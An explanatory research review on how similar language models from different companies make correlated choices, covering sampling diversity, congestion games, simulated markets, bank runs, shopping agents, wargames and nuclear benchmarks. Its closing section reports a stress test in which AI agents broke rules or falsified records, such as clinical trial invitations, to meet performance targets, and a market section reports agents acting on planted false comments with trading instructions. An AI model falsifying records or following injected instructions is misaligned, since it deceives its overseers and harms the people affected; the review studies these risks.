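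Asking for something unusual can also lead models to a new common answer. Parikh asked 44 models to name an unusual fruit, and 44% of the answers were durian and 34% rambutan. Two answers drawn at random would differ about 68% of the time, compared with at most 31% for the ordinary fruit prompt in the 105-model panel, where 83% of the answers were apple. Asking for an unusual fruit does make the answers more varied, but a person who wants a fruit few others will get is likely to receive durian.

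Another approach is verbalized sampling, in which the prompt asks for several answers with a probability for each. A program can then draw one at random instead of relying on the model's own sampling. This widens the range of answers from one model, and users of different models would also get more varied answers. But if every model listed the same candidates with the same probabilities, asking a second model would add no more variety than drawing again from the first.

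### Temperature and other sampling settings

Raising the temperature spreads a model's answers around the same favorite, so it mainly widens the range of that one model's answers. Even this effect can be tiny when the favorite's score is far ahead. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts that called for an even split between options. More than 94% of calls returned the same option, and in some cases its score was more than 14 above another option's. At temperature 1, a lead of 14 means odds of exp(14), or about 1.2 million to 1. Raising the temperature to 2 halves the lead, which still leaves odds of about 1,100 to 1.

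Users often cannot change the temperature. Requesting zero temperature had no effect on 47 models in the census, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onward.

Ansari's results show that sampling rules aren't the main cause of the concentration. At a temperature of 1, a common rule that drops the least likely tokens moved a median of 3.5% of the probability between numbers. Making the choice even would require moving 12 to 83 percentage points more of the probability in the assistants than in the base models they were paired with.

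Min-p sampling barely increased the variety of answers in the Artificial Hivemind study, and Jiang and colleagues took this as evidence that developers need to change training. Schaeffer and colleagues reject that inference because human ratings collected by min-p's inventors show no gain in diversity over ordinary sampling. Min-p's failure is therefore weak evidence that other sampling methods would fail too.

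### Using models from several companies

In the multilingual comparison by Davey and colleagues, the average similarity is 0.857 between two answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models. The human figure is 0.657, so using a different model for the second answer closes slightly more than half of the gap.

If many people each use one of M models and every model is equally popular, the expected similarity of two people's answers is

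0.857 / M + 0.750 × (1 − 1/M)

This gives 0.804 for two models and 0.771 for five, and the value can't fall below 0.750 however many models people use. Mixing models widens the pool of answers people receive, but it doesn't change the individual models or remove what they have in common.

The gain also depends on the task. On the Alternative Uses Task, answers from different companies' models differed hardly more than answers from different versions of Llama. Parikh describes asking three assistants for a one-word answer as drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution.

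### Training for variety

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on human answers to three large surveys. They divided the chance that two of a model's answers match by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a higher ratio means they are less varied. Three of the four models began with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, and with enough training data, all four came close to 1. On human solutions to programming problems, the ratios began between 0.74 and 1.64, and training moved them toward 1 from both sides. Supervised fine-tuning can widen the range of a model's answers when the examples come from a varied group of people.

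Skobelev and colleagues also proved a limit on the remaining error. If C is the chance that two answers match, then

|C_model − C_people| ≤ √KL

where KL is the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A divergence of 0.01, for example, guarantees that the two chances differ by no more than 0.1.

If every company trained its model to match the same human distribution exactly, the models would not differ from one another. Their pooled answers would still vary as much as people's, because each model's own answers would vary that much. But this variety would depend on random sampling, and at a temperature of zero every model would give the most common answer.

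Later training can also make a commercial model's answers more varied. An earlier version of DeepSeek's V3 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 census categories, while V3.2, which had further training, did so in only 7. The two versions' most common answers differed in 40 categories. One model that departs from the usual answers makes the panel's answers slightly more varied, but most models in the panel still give the usual ones.

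Some newer methods reward variety directly. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes three of them. DivPO keeps rare but good answers when it selects training data, Spectrum Tuning trains on many valid answers to the same request, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward causes the narrowing, and that the KL penalty only limits it. It proposes dividing an outcome's reward by its current probability, so that a common outcome earns less.

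All of these methods aim to make the trained model's answers more varied. If several companies used them, answers across the whole population of models would probably become more varied too. But as these papers describe them, none of the methods rewards a model for differing from other companies' models, so the models could still share the same most common answer or all shift to the same new one.

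## How similar choices turn into simultaneous action

Models can give uniform answers without causing sudden changes. If nearly every shopping agent (a program that uses a language model to choose and buy goods) always picks the same stapler, the maker soon learns how many to produce. Trouble is more likely when the agents switch together from one product to another and nobody knows in advance which they will pick. Synchronized action, in which many systems make the same choice at about the same time without communicating, therefore depends both on how closely the systems agree in each situation and on how their shared choice changes between situations.

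### The size of a collective swing

Suppose N systems each choose between options A and B. In a given situation, each system picks A with probability q, independently of the others, so the share that picks A is about q. The value of q varies across situations, with mean p. Across all situations, each system picks A with probability p, and its choice, counted as 1 for A and 0 for B, has variance p(1 − p).

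Two systems both pick A with probability q² in a given situation. Averaged over situations, this is p² + Var(q), whereas it would be p² if their choices were unrelated. The excess, Var(q), is the covariance of the two choices, and dividing it by the variance of one choice gives their correlation:

ρ = Var(q) / (p(1 − p))

The variance of the total number choosing A is the sum of N single variances and N(N − 1) covariances, which comes to

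N p(1 − p) [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The table applies these formulas to 1,000 systems.

| Share choosing A | Average number choosing A | Correlation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every situation | 500 | 0 | 16 |
| 0.4 or 0.6, equally often | 500 | 0.04 | 101 |
| 0.05 or 0.95, equally often | 500 | 0.81 | 450 |
| 0.95 in every situation | 950 | 0 | 7 |

In the last two rows, 95% of the systems agree in every situation. When they always favor A, the total is easier to predict than if each system tossed a coin. When the favored option changes, the total jumps between about 50 and 950. The modal share for a single question can't distinguish these cases. For example, 95% of census replies named oak, which shows how strongly the models agree but not whether a different wording would lead most of them to name maple.

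Wynes, Shah and Milardović found a status quo bias that is a real example of q changing. Chatbots supported existing plans about 70% of the time and new ones about 34%. If 1,000 people each asked about a plan, and the plans were equally likely to be all existing or all new, this difference alone would produce a correlation of 0.13 between the answers and a standard deviation of about 180 in the number of supportive answers.

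Even a small correlation matters in a large group. A correlation of 0.04 makes the standard deviation six times as large as independent choices would, and adding systems doesn't help much. Dividing the variance of the total by N² gives the variance of the share choosing A:

(1 − ρ) p(1 − p) / N + ρ p(1 − p)

The first term shrinks as the group grows, but the second doesn't depend on the group's size, N. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) calls the second term a floor. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same idea as an effective number of independent agents, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.04, 1,000 systems are equivalent to about 24 independent ones, and at 0.81 they are equivalent to one or two.

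When many systems rely on a few models, large swings can occur even if different companies' models answer independently. Suppose that 1,000 systems are divided equally among five models, each model gives all its users the same answer, and the five answers are independent coin tosses. The average correlation between two systems is then about 0.2, because a fifth of the pairs share a model, and the number of systems giving a particular answer has a standard deviation of 224. Similarity between companies' models makes the swings larger.

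### When acting alike helps and when it harms

Acting alike helps when people or programs have to match one another. Two friends separated in a city will find each other sooner if they think of the same landmark, and drivers are safer when everyone keeps to the same side of the road. The census figures imply that two language models trying to name the same tree without communicating would succeed at least 90% of the time, since each says oak with probability 0.95 and both would say it with probability 0.95². A more varied group would do worse at this task.

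Similar choices cause harm when an option gets worse as more participants choose it, as with a crowded road. The standard example is the El Farol problem, which the economist Brian Arthur named after a bar in Santa Fe. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes a group of people who decide independently each week whether to go, knowing only past attendance. The bar is pleasant only when attendance is below a certain level.

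*AI-Farol* (2026) notes that deduction alone can't solve the El Farol bar problem, in which each person wants to go to a bar only if it won't be crowded. If sound reasoning led everyone to expect a quiet night, everyone would go and the expectation would be wrong. The minority game simplifies the problem to an odd number of players choosing between two options, and those who pick the less popular option win. A group does well in such games only if its members choose differently from one another.

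In a bank run, a depositor who expects others to withdraw is better off withdrawing too, before the money runs out, so people have a reason to copy one another even though they all end up worse off. In a fire sale, many owners sell the same asset at once and push down its price, which may force others to sell.

### Congestion games

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic play the El Farol game in groups of three or four. In each of 30 to 100 rounds, every agent chose whether to request one unit of a limited resource. An agent won a point if it requested a unit when there was enough for everyone, or if it stayed out when there wasn't. Otherwise it lost a point. The agents saw recent attendance but couldn't communicate.

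With four agents and two units, requests exceeded supply in 72.5% of rounds for large models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in 53.8% for small ones. Four agents deciding by coin toss would exceed it in 5 of 16 cases, or 31.25%. Mori and Johnson suggest that agents that reason alike about the same history end up acting together. They also caution that the runs with large and small models differed in other ways, which may explain part of the gap.

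A high overload rate doesn't by itself show that the agents changed their choices together. Four agents that each made a request 74% of the time, independently of one another, would exceed the supply in 72% of rounds. When three agents with matching personality prompts competed for one unit, overload ranged from 25% for agents told to be cautious to 89% for agents told to be optimistic, but the agents' sequences of choices were almost uncorrelated in every group. The optimistic agents overloaded the resource because they all requested it nearly all the time, rather than because they switched their choices at the same moments.

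The experiment had no human players. Mori and Johnson cite earlier work by Chmura and Pitz, in which people's attendance also oscillated, often reached extremes and rarely settled at an equilibrium. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), 20 language model agents could talk to one another and move around, and attendance settled slightly above the bar's capacity. The evidence that models handle congestion worse than people is therefore weak, although the agents that Mori and Johnson tested did worse than if they had chosen by coin toss.

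### Simulated markets

In a market, agents affect one another through the price. del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, repeated a laboratory experiment in which six people forecast a price for 50 rounds and earned more for accurate forecasts. They replaced the people with six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

One version resembles a market for crops, in which farmers who expect a high price grow more and so drive the price down. Apart from small random shocks, the price in each round is

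(20/21) × (123 − average forecast)

and it stays at 60 if everyone forecasts 60. If three players forecast 70 and three forecast 50, their errors cancel and the price is still 60. If all six forecast 70, the price falls to about 50.5. When everyone simply expects the last price to continue, the price jumps from one side of 60 to the other each round, and the deviation takes about 14 rounds to halve.

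People usually reached the equilibrium within ten rounds. GPT-4 took 10 to 15, and GPT-3.5 took about 25, with repeated swings. In the second version, which resembles a stock market, higher forecasts raise the price. Both models followed trends there, as people did, but GPT-3.5 took much longer than people to reverse a rising price.

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also fitted a simple forecasting rule to each player and found that people's rules varied more than the models' did. This lower variety may have prolonged GPT-3.5's swings, but it can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4's rules were also less varied than people's and its crop market settled almost as fast. How much the models remembered mattered more. When GPT-4 could see its reasoning from only one previous round, its prices did not converge in either market. The models date from 2023 and come from one company, so the experiment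 says little about a mixed population.

Lower variety can also stabilize a market. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) adapted a classic experiment in which people trade an asset with a known value and often create a bubble followed by a crash. Some of the markets used one model and others used several. The models' trading strategies varied less than people's, but prices stayed near the asset's true value and bubbles were small. The models could work out that value from the instructions, so the strategies they shared were mostly correct.

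Ross and colleagues looked for correlation between models' trades after removing this correct response. They gave seven models from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views, then subtracted the part of each model's trades that the gap explained. Pooling any number of such models would still leave about half of a single model's remaining variance. Correlations were higher between more capable models, but not significantly higher between models from the same company.

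The study didn't test people, so it doesn't show whether human traders given the same scenarios would be less correlated. Some of the correlation may be a sensible response to the analysts' views and price trends that all the models saw. The link with capability rests on only seven models. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on models from several companies to cancel out one another's mistakes.

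### Central bank research on herding and runs

Central banks have begun to study whether AI could make financial crises worse. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the bank is simulating herding that could amplify a selloff. Its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, used her June 2026 speech *Agents of change* to call on central banks to adapt quickly as AI agents change markets and payments.

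*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a paper for the US Federal Reserve, repeats an experiment that earlier researchers ran with 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, and each trader gets a private signal about its value that is right 70% of the time. Traders act one after another and can see earlier trades. A trader herds by ignoring the private signal and following the crowd.

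Four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon followed their private signals in 61% of decisions under one set of rules and 97% under another, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. The models made the same trade regardless of their signal in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people, and in those cases the models traded against the crowd.

This result doesn't rule out synchronized action, because the experiment gave each trader a separate signal. Suppose that 1,000 traders always follow their signals. With separate signals, about 700 buy when the asset is valuable and about 300 when it is worthless, so the correlation between any two traders' decisions is 0.16. If they all get the same signal, either all of them buy or none do, and the correlation is 1. Because models follow signals more faithfully than people do, they would act more alike than people whenever the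 signal is public. Hansen and Lee say they did not set out to study the effects of many firms using similar models.

Instructions could also make the models herd. Under the second set of rules, following the crowd was sometimes more profitable, but the models didn't do it until Hansen and Lee told them when it was. They then herded in 47% of decisions. A bank that tuned its trading models for profit might also make them herd.

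In a study published by the European Central Bank, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, tested whether AI investors would start a run on a fund. The full paper, *Ex Machina* by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, sets out the game. Of 50 investors, 30 choose whether to withdraw now and get 1, or stay and get

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

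where θ measures the strength of the economy and W is the number who withdraw. The factor 1.25 reflects the cost to the fund of selling assets in a hurry.

At θ = 0.6, an investor who stays gets 1.2 if nobody withdraws but only about 0.79 if the other 29 do. The investor does best by doing what the others do. Everyone should withdraw below θ = 0.5 and stay above 0.77, but between those values either outcome is an equilibrium.

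The investors were 30 copies of DeepSeek-R1 with identical instructions and a temperature of zero. They were unanimous when the economy was weak or strong. In between, some withdrew and some stayed because they reached different conclusions about what the others would do. The instructions gave them no reason to prefer one conclusion, so the small variations in output that remained at zero temperature were enough to divide them. Identical models can therefore act differently in the same situation.

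More surprisingly, the copies acted more alike when each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ instead of the true value. They formed similar expectations and mostly withdrew below a common threshold. Anand and colleagues also tested simple algorithms that learn by trial and error. When the fund could default, these algorithms learned to avoid the occasional total loss and all withdrew, even when the economy was strong. The study used only one language model and had no human investors, so it can't show whether a mixed population would split more or less than people do.

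### Shopping agents

When AI agents shop for people, many of them choose from the same list of options. According to *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), Amazon's Alexa for Shopping already fills carts and makes routine purchases, and Meta's Muse can buy products with the user's approval.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online store and asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose one of eight products in each of eight categories. They gave the models no preferences and told them to pick what would suit a typical person. In some categories, the models mostly chose a few products, and they never chose certain brands of stapler. But the models sometimes differed in how often they chose a product. Claude picked one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two picked it about 25% of the time.

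The models also responded differently to a product's position on the page. The fitted coefficients imply that with eight identical products, GPT-4.1 would choose the one at the top left about 37% of the time and Claude about 11%. But all three models favored the top row, which would get 77% of Claude's choices, 74% of GPT-4.1's and 59% of Gemini's. If a store moved a product from one row to the other, demand for it from all three would shift in the same direction.

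Events of this kind can suddenly shift choices that had been steadily concentrated on the same products. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the products it chose and switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. An update like this affects every customer whose agent uses the model, whereas one person's change of mind affects a single sale. Sellers can cause shifts too. When Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite a product's description to appeal to the shopping agents, the product's market share rose by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average.

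Allouah and colleagues did not show the same pages to human shoppers, so their results don't show that models concentrate their choices more than people do. Real users would also state a budget or a favorite color, which would spread out their agents' choices.

### What different deployments change

Companies rarely deploy a model under the conditions used in experiments. Two banks that use the same model will give it different instructions, connect it to different data and run it at different times. These differences should make the banks' choices less alike than laboratory results suggest. The size of this effect depends on where the variation in the agents' choices comes from.

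Ross and colleagues divide the variation into three parts. The first is common to agents built on the same family of models, the second comes from circumstances that all agents share, and the third is specific to each agent. Two agents from the same family share the first two parts, while agents from different families share only the second. The correlation between two agents is the variation they share divided by the total variation. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens when a news event makes the shared circumstances matter more.

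| | Quiet period | Common news event |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from the model family | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Variance from common circumstances | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Variance specific to each agent | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Correlation, same family | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Correlation, different families | 0.20 | 0.56 |

The agents' own instructions and data vary as much as before, but they now account for less of what each agent does. A test on an ordinary day could therefore greatly underestimate how alike the agents would be during a crisis. The calculation also assumes that different families share only their circumstances. If their training gives them similar habits, the correlation between families is higher in both columns.

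Begin and colleagues measured how much some of these differences help in a simulated prediction market, where small models bet on the answers to factual questions. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for agents using the same model and 0.40 for agents using different companies' models. Ten agents were therefore equivalent to 1.4 independent agents in the first case and 2.2 in the second. Giving agents different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. These figures measure shared errors, so for free choices they are a better guide to the direction of the effects than to their size.

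Different instructions don't always produce different actions. Hansen and Lee told models to act as a professional trader, a robo-advisor or an ordinary person driven partly by greed and fear, and the trades hardly changed. Mori and Johnson's personality prompts had large effects, but some of them directly addressed the decision, for example by telling an agent to avoid crowds. Adding a company's name and house style to the prompt may have little effect on which option its agent picks.

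A designer can also add randomness directly. In some of their runs, Mori and Johnson reversed each agent's final choice with a probability of 15%. They recommend this over raising the temperature, because a higher temperature may leave the decision unchanged. In the earlier example with shares of 0.05 or 0.95, these reversals would change the shares to 0.185 or 0.815. The correlation would fall from 0.81 to 0.40 and the standard deviation from 450 to 315, still about 20 times what independent choices would give. However, each agent would go against its own judgment about one time in seven.

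Differences in timing help keep agents from all making the same choice when early choices discourage later ones. A navigation agent that checks traffic a few minutes after the others can see that a road has filled up and choose another. In a market, where early sales can encourage later ones, differences in timing may not help, because the first sales lower the price and give slower agents a reason to sell. Events such as an interest-rate announcement or a software update also remove much of the difference in timing, since every agent reacts to them at once.

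Ross and colleagues tested the effect of common news in simulated markets. Each market combined one language model's agents with traders who bought and sold at random. As the language models' share of the market rose, prices tracked the asset's true value more closely. The researchers then gave every agent eight false comments per round, all saying that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When only language model agents traded, the price's average error was five to seven times as large as when only random traders did. Only 42% to 68% of trades, depending on the model, moved the price toward the true value, compared with all trades when agents saw the same number of mixed, uninformative comments.

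The comments also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so part of the effect came from the agents following it. Human traders who received only false reports might have made the same mistake. Each market contained only one language model, but the false news moved prices the wrong way with all three models tested (two Claude models and one Gemini model), which suggests that mixing them would have given little protection.

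## Whether the uniformity carries over to unfamiliar situations

Synchronized action is most worrying in novel situations, meaning those unlike anything in the models' training data and tests, because nobody can check the models' behavior there in advance. The argument that many systems would act alike in such a situation has four premises and a conclusion:

1. In familiar tests, models from different companies choose more alike than people do.
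2. They do so because they share dispositions (general tendencies in how they weigh options) and not only because they have learned the same stock answers.
3. The same dispositions govern what models do in novel situations.
4. Many systems meet the same novel situation at about the same time.
5. Those systems will therefore act alike.

The evidence that language models are more alike than people on familiar tests is good for single words and creativity tests, less certain for long text and weak for economic games. Much of it also concerns stock answers. Most models name an oak when asked for a tree, but this reveals little about what they would do in an emergency. Biases that appear across many different questions are better evidence of shared dispositions. For example, six chatbots preferred existing policies to new ones in 24 invented trade-offs, and models from different companies tend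 to give the same few moral reasons. But those questions were about ordinary matters, such as wind turbines and quarrels between friends.

Some unfamiliar events, such as a market crash or a large power cut, reach thousands of systems within minutes, while others, such as one customer's odd request, reach only one. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for cases where one novel scenario triggers all the agents at once and their agreement is mistaken for reliability. The paper rates the risk highest when all the agents use the same base model, so its argument is weaker for models from different companies.

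### Two dams and four cases

Suppose two dams hold back two branches of a river, and each operator follows the advice of a different company's model. A storm is coming. Releasing water now will certainly flood some farmland, while holding it back creates a small risk of a much larger flood. Careful engineers disagree about which is better. The river can carry the water from one dam, but if both release at once, the town downstream will flood.

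| What the two models believe | What they advise | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Both expect twice as much rain as is really coming | Both advise release | Floods |
| Both expect twice as much rain as is really coming | One advises release, the other holding | Stays dry |
| Both know the correct forecast | Both advise release | Floods |
| Both know the correct forecast | One advises release, the other holding | Stays dry |

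The town floods in two cases. In one of them, neither model has made a factual mistake, so a better forecast can't prevent the flood, and an engineer who reviewed either recommendation alone would find it reasonable. The town does not flood if two models share the false forecast but weigh certain damage against possible damage differently. Ross and colleagues describe correlated errors as a structural consequence of shared models, but studies of such errors can't distinguish between the two cases in which neither model makes an error.

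### Scattered choices or a shared default

A novel situation has no stock answer, and there are two opposite predictions about what models do without one.

One prediction is that models' choices will differ more in unfamiliar situations. In the One-Word Census, models agreed least on categories with no single typical member, such as virtues, sounds and smells, where the most common answer made up at most 30% of replies. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to expect this. People who must make the same choice without communicating often pick a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone. If different options stand out to different models, their choices may not match even when each model is competent.

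The other prediction is that models fall back on a shared default, as their shared second choices and frequent choice of "serendipity" suggest. When Parikh asked for an unusual fruit, the number of different answers rose from 4 to 12, but the top three still made up 84% of the replies. The variety in models' answers also has to be compared with the variety in people's, which might be even greater.

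Teo proposes that defaults could reach new situations because a model assigns a game to a known category and applies the behavior it learned for that category, without working through the details. Teo's Qwen 2.5 models cooperated more in a public goods game with no fixed end than in one with a known number of rounds. But they did not start keeping their tokens when the prompt announced the final round, even though nobody could respond afterward. In a related theoretical paper, Teo predicts that in games absent from the training data, models will depart from the textbook solution in ways that follow patterns learned in training. Those patterns could be similar across different companies' models, because the companies train on much of the same text.

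Evidence from larger models counts against this account. In Affonso's repeated games, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro almost stopped cooperating in the last round, so they responded to their position in the game. Reliance on categories may be limited to smaller models, or to one model family.

A small change of wording can determine which prediction comes true. In the census, diamond's share of the answers rose from 30% to 88% when "a gemstone" became "a precious stone". If many systems read the same news report about an emergency, its wording could have a similar effect.

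### Wargames with human players

Crisis simulations are closer to the situations the argument is about. In a wargame, players take the roles of leaders or advisers in an invented conflict and choose what to do as it develops.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 people with backgrounds in national security play a wargame in 48 teams. The game was set in 2026, during a confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The teams chose from 21 actions over two moves. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then played the same game 80 times each, writing out a discussion among six players before every decision.

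GPT-3.5 chose actions about as often as the human teams did on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. Each action was a yes-or-no choice, so where the frequencies matched, repeated games with one model varied about as much as games with different teams of experts. However, 48 teams are too few to reveal small differences.

All three models differed from the experts in some of the same ways. In the first move, they more often ordered forces to hold fire unless fired upon, and in the second, they more often expanded defense production. But GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two to order fire on the Chinese boats, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o made more use of intelligence and cyber operations.

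Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices. In the trust game, by contrast, changing a model's persona affected how much it returned more than switching to another company's model did. Giving systems different characters may therefore not be enough to make their choices differ in a crisis. But all three models came from OpenAI and are now old, so the experiment can't show whether different companies' models act alike.

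In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared models from six companies with groups of students in American universities, using four simulations about the Middle East, tensions over Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each group played one country or organization and made an economic, a security and a political decision in each round, choosing from three to six options. Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Mistral and Qwen received the same briefings and options.

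The six models' agreement with one another was 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Adding the students as a seventh respondent lowered this only to 0.39, but the small drop understates how much the students differed from the models, because the students add only six pairs to the models' 15. If the score is roughly an average over pairs, agreement between a model and the students averaged about 0.34. The models were therefore somewhat more like one another than like the students, but far from uniform. In the first round, Gemini chose the same action as the students 54% of the time and Grok 25%.

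In the second round, the models agreed less with each other and with the students. Solopova and colleagues suggest that models start from shared rules of thumb and then update their strategies differently. In Affonso's games, too, models cooperated similarly in the first round but very differently in the last. If this pattern is general, models are most likely to act in sync when they first respond to a shock.

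Two features of the design could also explain part of the drop. The wildfire simulation, where models and students agreed most, had only one round. Where there were two rounds, the prompt asked each model for both sets of choices in a single reply, whereas the students learned the results of the first round before making their second set of choices.

The models' reasons were more alike than their actions. Every model most often justified its choice by the need for stability and de-escalation, which was the main theme of 34% to 38% of explanations. Perhaps their choices still differed because several options in a crisis can each seem to be the stabilizing one.

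The study has only one human group for each role, so it can't show how much groups in the same role would have disagreed. The models were unusually alike if two human groups playing the same country would have matched only a quarter of the time, but not if they would have matched half the time.

### Nuclear and foreign-policy decisions

Other tests include more models and scenarios but no human players. An early one, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), found that models other than GPT-4 rarely de-escalated even when the scenario was neutral, whereas people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious. It suggests that research on international relations mostly analyzes how conflicts escalate, and that models trained on it learned the same emphasis. If this hypothesis is correct, the models' shared tendency has a shared cause.

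*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven later models on 400 scenarios written by experts. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Yet all seven had some bias toward particular countries, and they often advised China and Russia to act with more restraint than the United States and Britain. Models can differ in how aggressive they usually are and still shift in the same direction when the country changes.

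*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models from American and Chinese companies. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about four kinds of decision: how far to escalate a conflict, whether to join an arms-control agreement, how strongly to act against another country's nuclear program, and whether to seek nuclear weapons. Varying the countries and adding sentences produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times.

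| Decision | Pairs of models that differ significantly, out of 28 | Range across models | Prompts on which a model's five runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating a conflict | 27 | Nuclear threat or use: 8% to 23% | 43% |
| Joining an arms-control agreement | 10 | Refusal to cooperate: 41% to 72% | 65% |
| Acting against another country's program | 5 | Strongest intervention: under 1% to 9% | 63% |
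| Seeking nuclear weapons | 0 | Decision not to seek them: 99% to 100% | 99% |

The models were almost unanimous against seeking nuclear weapons and differed most on escalation. The similarity between any two models also varied by subject. DeepSeek and GLM were the most similar pair on escalation but far apart on arms control. An overall measure of similarity between two companies' models would therefore poorly predict how similarly they would handle a new kind of decision.

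Statistically significant differences can still be small in practice, because a test with about 380,000 answers can detect slight differences. The models with the lowest and highest rates of choosing a nuclear option did so in 8% and 23% of cases. If their choices were independent, they would still agree on whether to choose one in 0.08 × 0.23 + 0.92 × 0.77 = 73% of cases.

Individual models also varied between runs, choosing a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others on 24% of escalation prompts. A tendency to choose options by position may explain a little of this, since the order of the options changed every time and Llama chose whichever of the two arms-control options came second 65% of the time. Whatever its source, independent variation within a model makes a large group of systems less likely to all act the same way.

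The country that the model advised affected how often it chose a nuclear option more than the added sentences about threats to the state's survival did. On average, models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States, and seven of the eight chose one most often for North Korea. By the formula in the previous section, a difference of that size between two equally common situations would produce a correlation of about 0.07 between systems' choices. Some of the difference may be sound advice, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Two opponents who consult the same model may therefore get different recommendations.

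Fixed answer options can hide similarities between models. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Some of the disagreement over whether to cooperate may therefore arise because models that share a preference for conditional cooperation had to answer yes or no.

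In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play whole crises against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers, in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each of three levels of escalation. Tactical weapons are for use on the battlefield, and strategic strikes hit the opponent's homeland.

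| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | Full strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The 95% in the title of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to alerts and threats by both sides, not the use of weapons. GPT-5.2 reached full strategic war only because simulated accidents raised the level of escalation it had chosen.

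The models were most alike in avoiding concessions. Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose one in any game, even when it was losing. The mildest option they chose, a return to the starting position, made up 6.9% of actions. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for models to choose, or that the models treated any concession as fatal to their reputation. Human leaders sometimes make concessions, but no people played these games, so the size of the difference is unknown.

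A deadline removed one of the largest differences between the models. In games without one, GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons 17% of the time, and its median peak on the 1,000-point escalation scale was 175. With a deadline, it used them in every game and its median peak was 900. Claude's median peak was about 850 with or without a deadline. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines.

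The two nuclear studies seem to conflict. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of escalation answers in the benchmark, but the models used them in 64% to 86% of their games. Having more chances to use them in a game explains only part of the gap, because at 2% per turn a player would use one in about 28% of games of average length (16 turns). The setting must also matter, and it moved all three companies' models the same way. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, while the other two companies had different versions in each. Near-uniform restraint on single questions therefore did not predict what models would do in a long contest against an opponent.

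### Agents under pressure

Stress tests of AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, show larger differences between companies. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 40 tasks in which they could meet a performance target only by breaking a rule. In one task, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. It could report the shortfall or falsify records. Each task had two versions, one that demanded the result and one that only gave the agent an incentive to achieve it.

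Claude Opus 4.7 broke the rules in none of its 80 runs. GPT-5.5 broke them in 21% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 44% and Grok 4.20 in 63%. Most of the 12 models broke them in at least a quarter of runs. A mixed group of these agents would behave differently from one another on such a task, and the outcome would depend on which company's model each firm had chosen.

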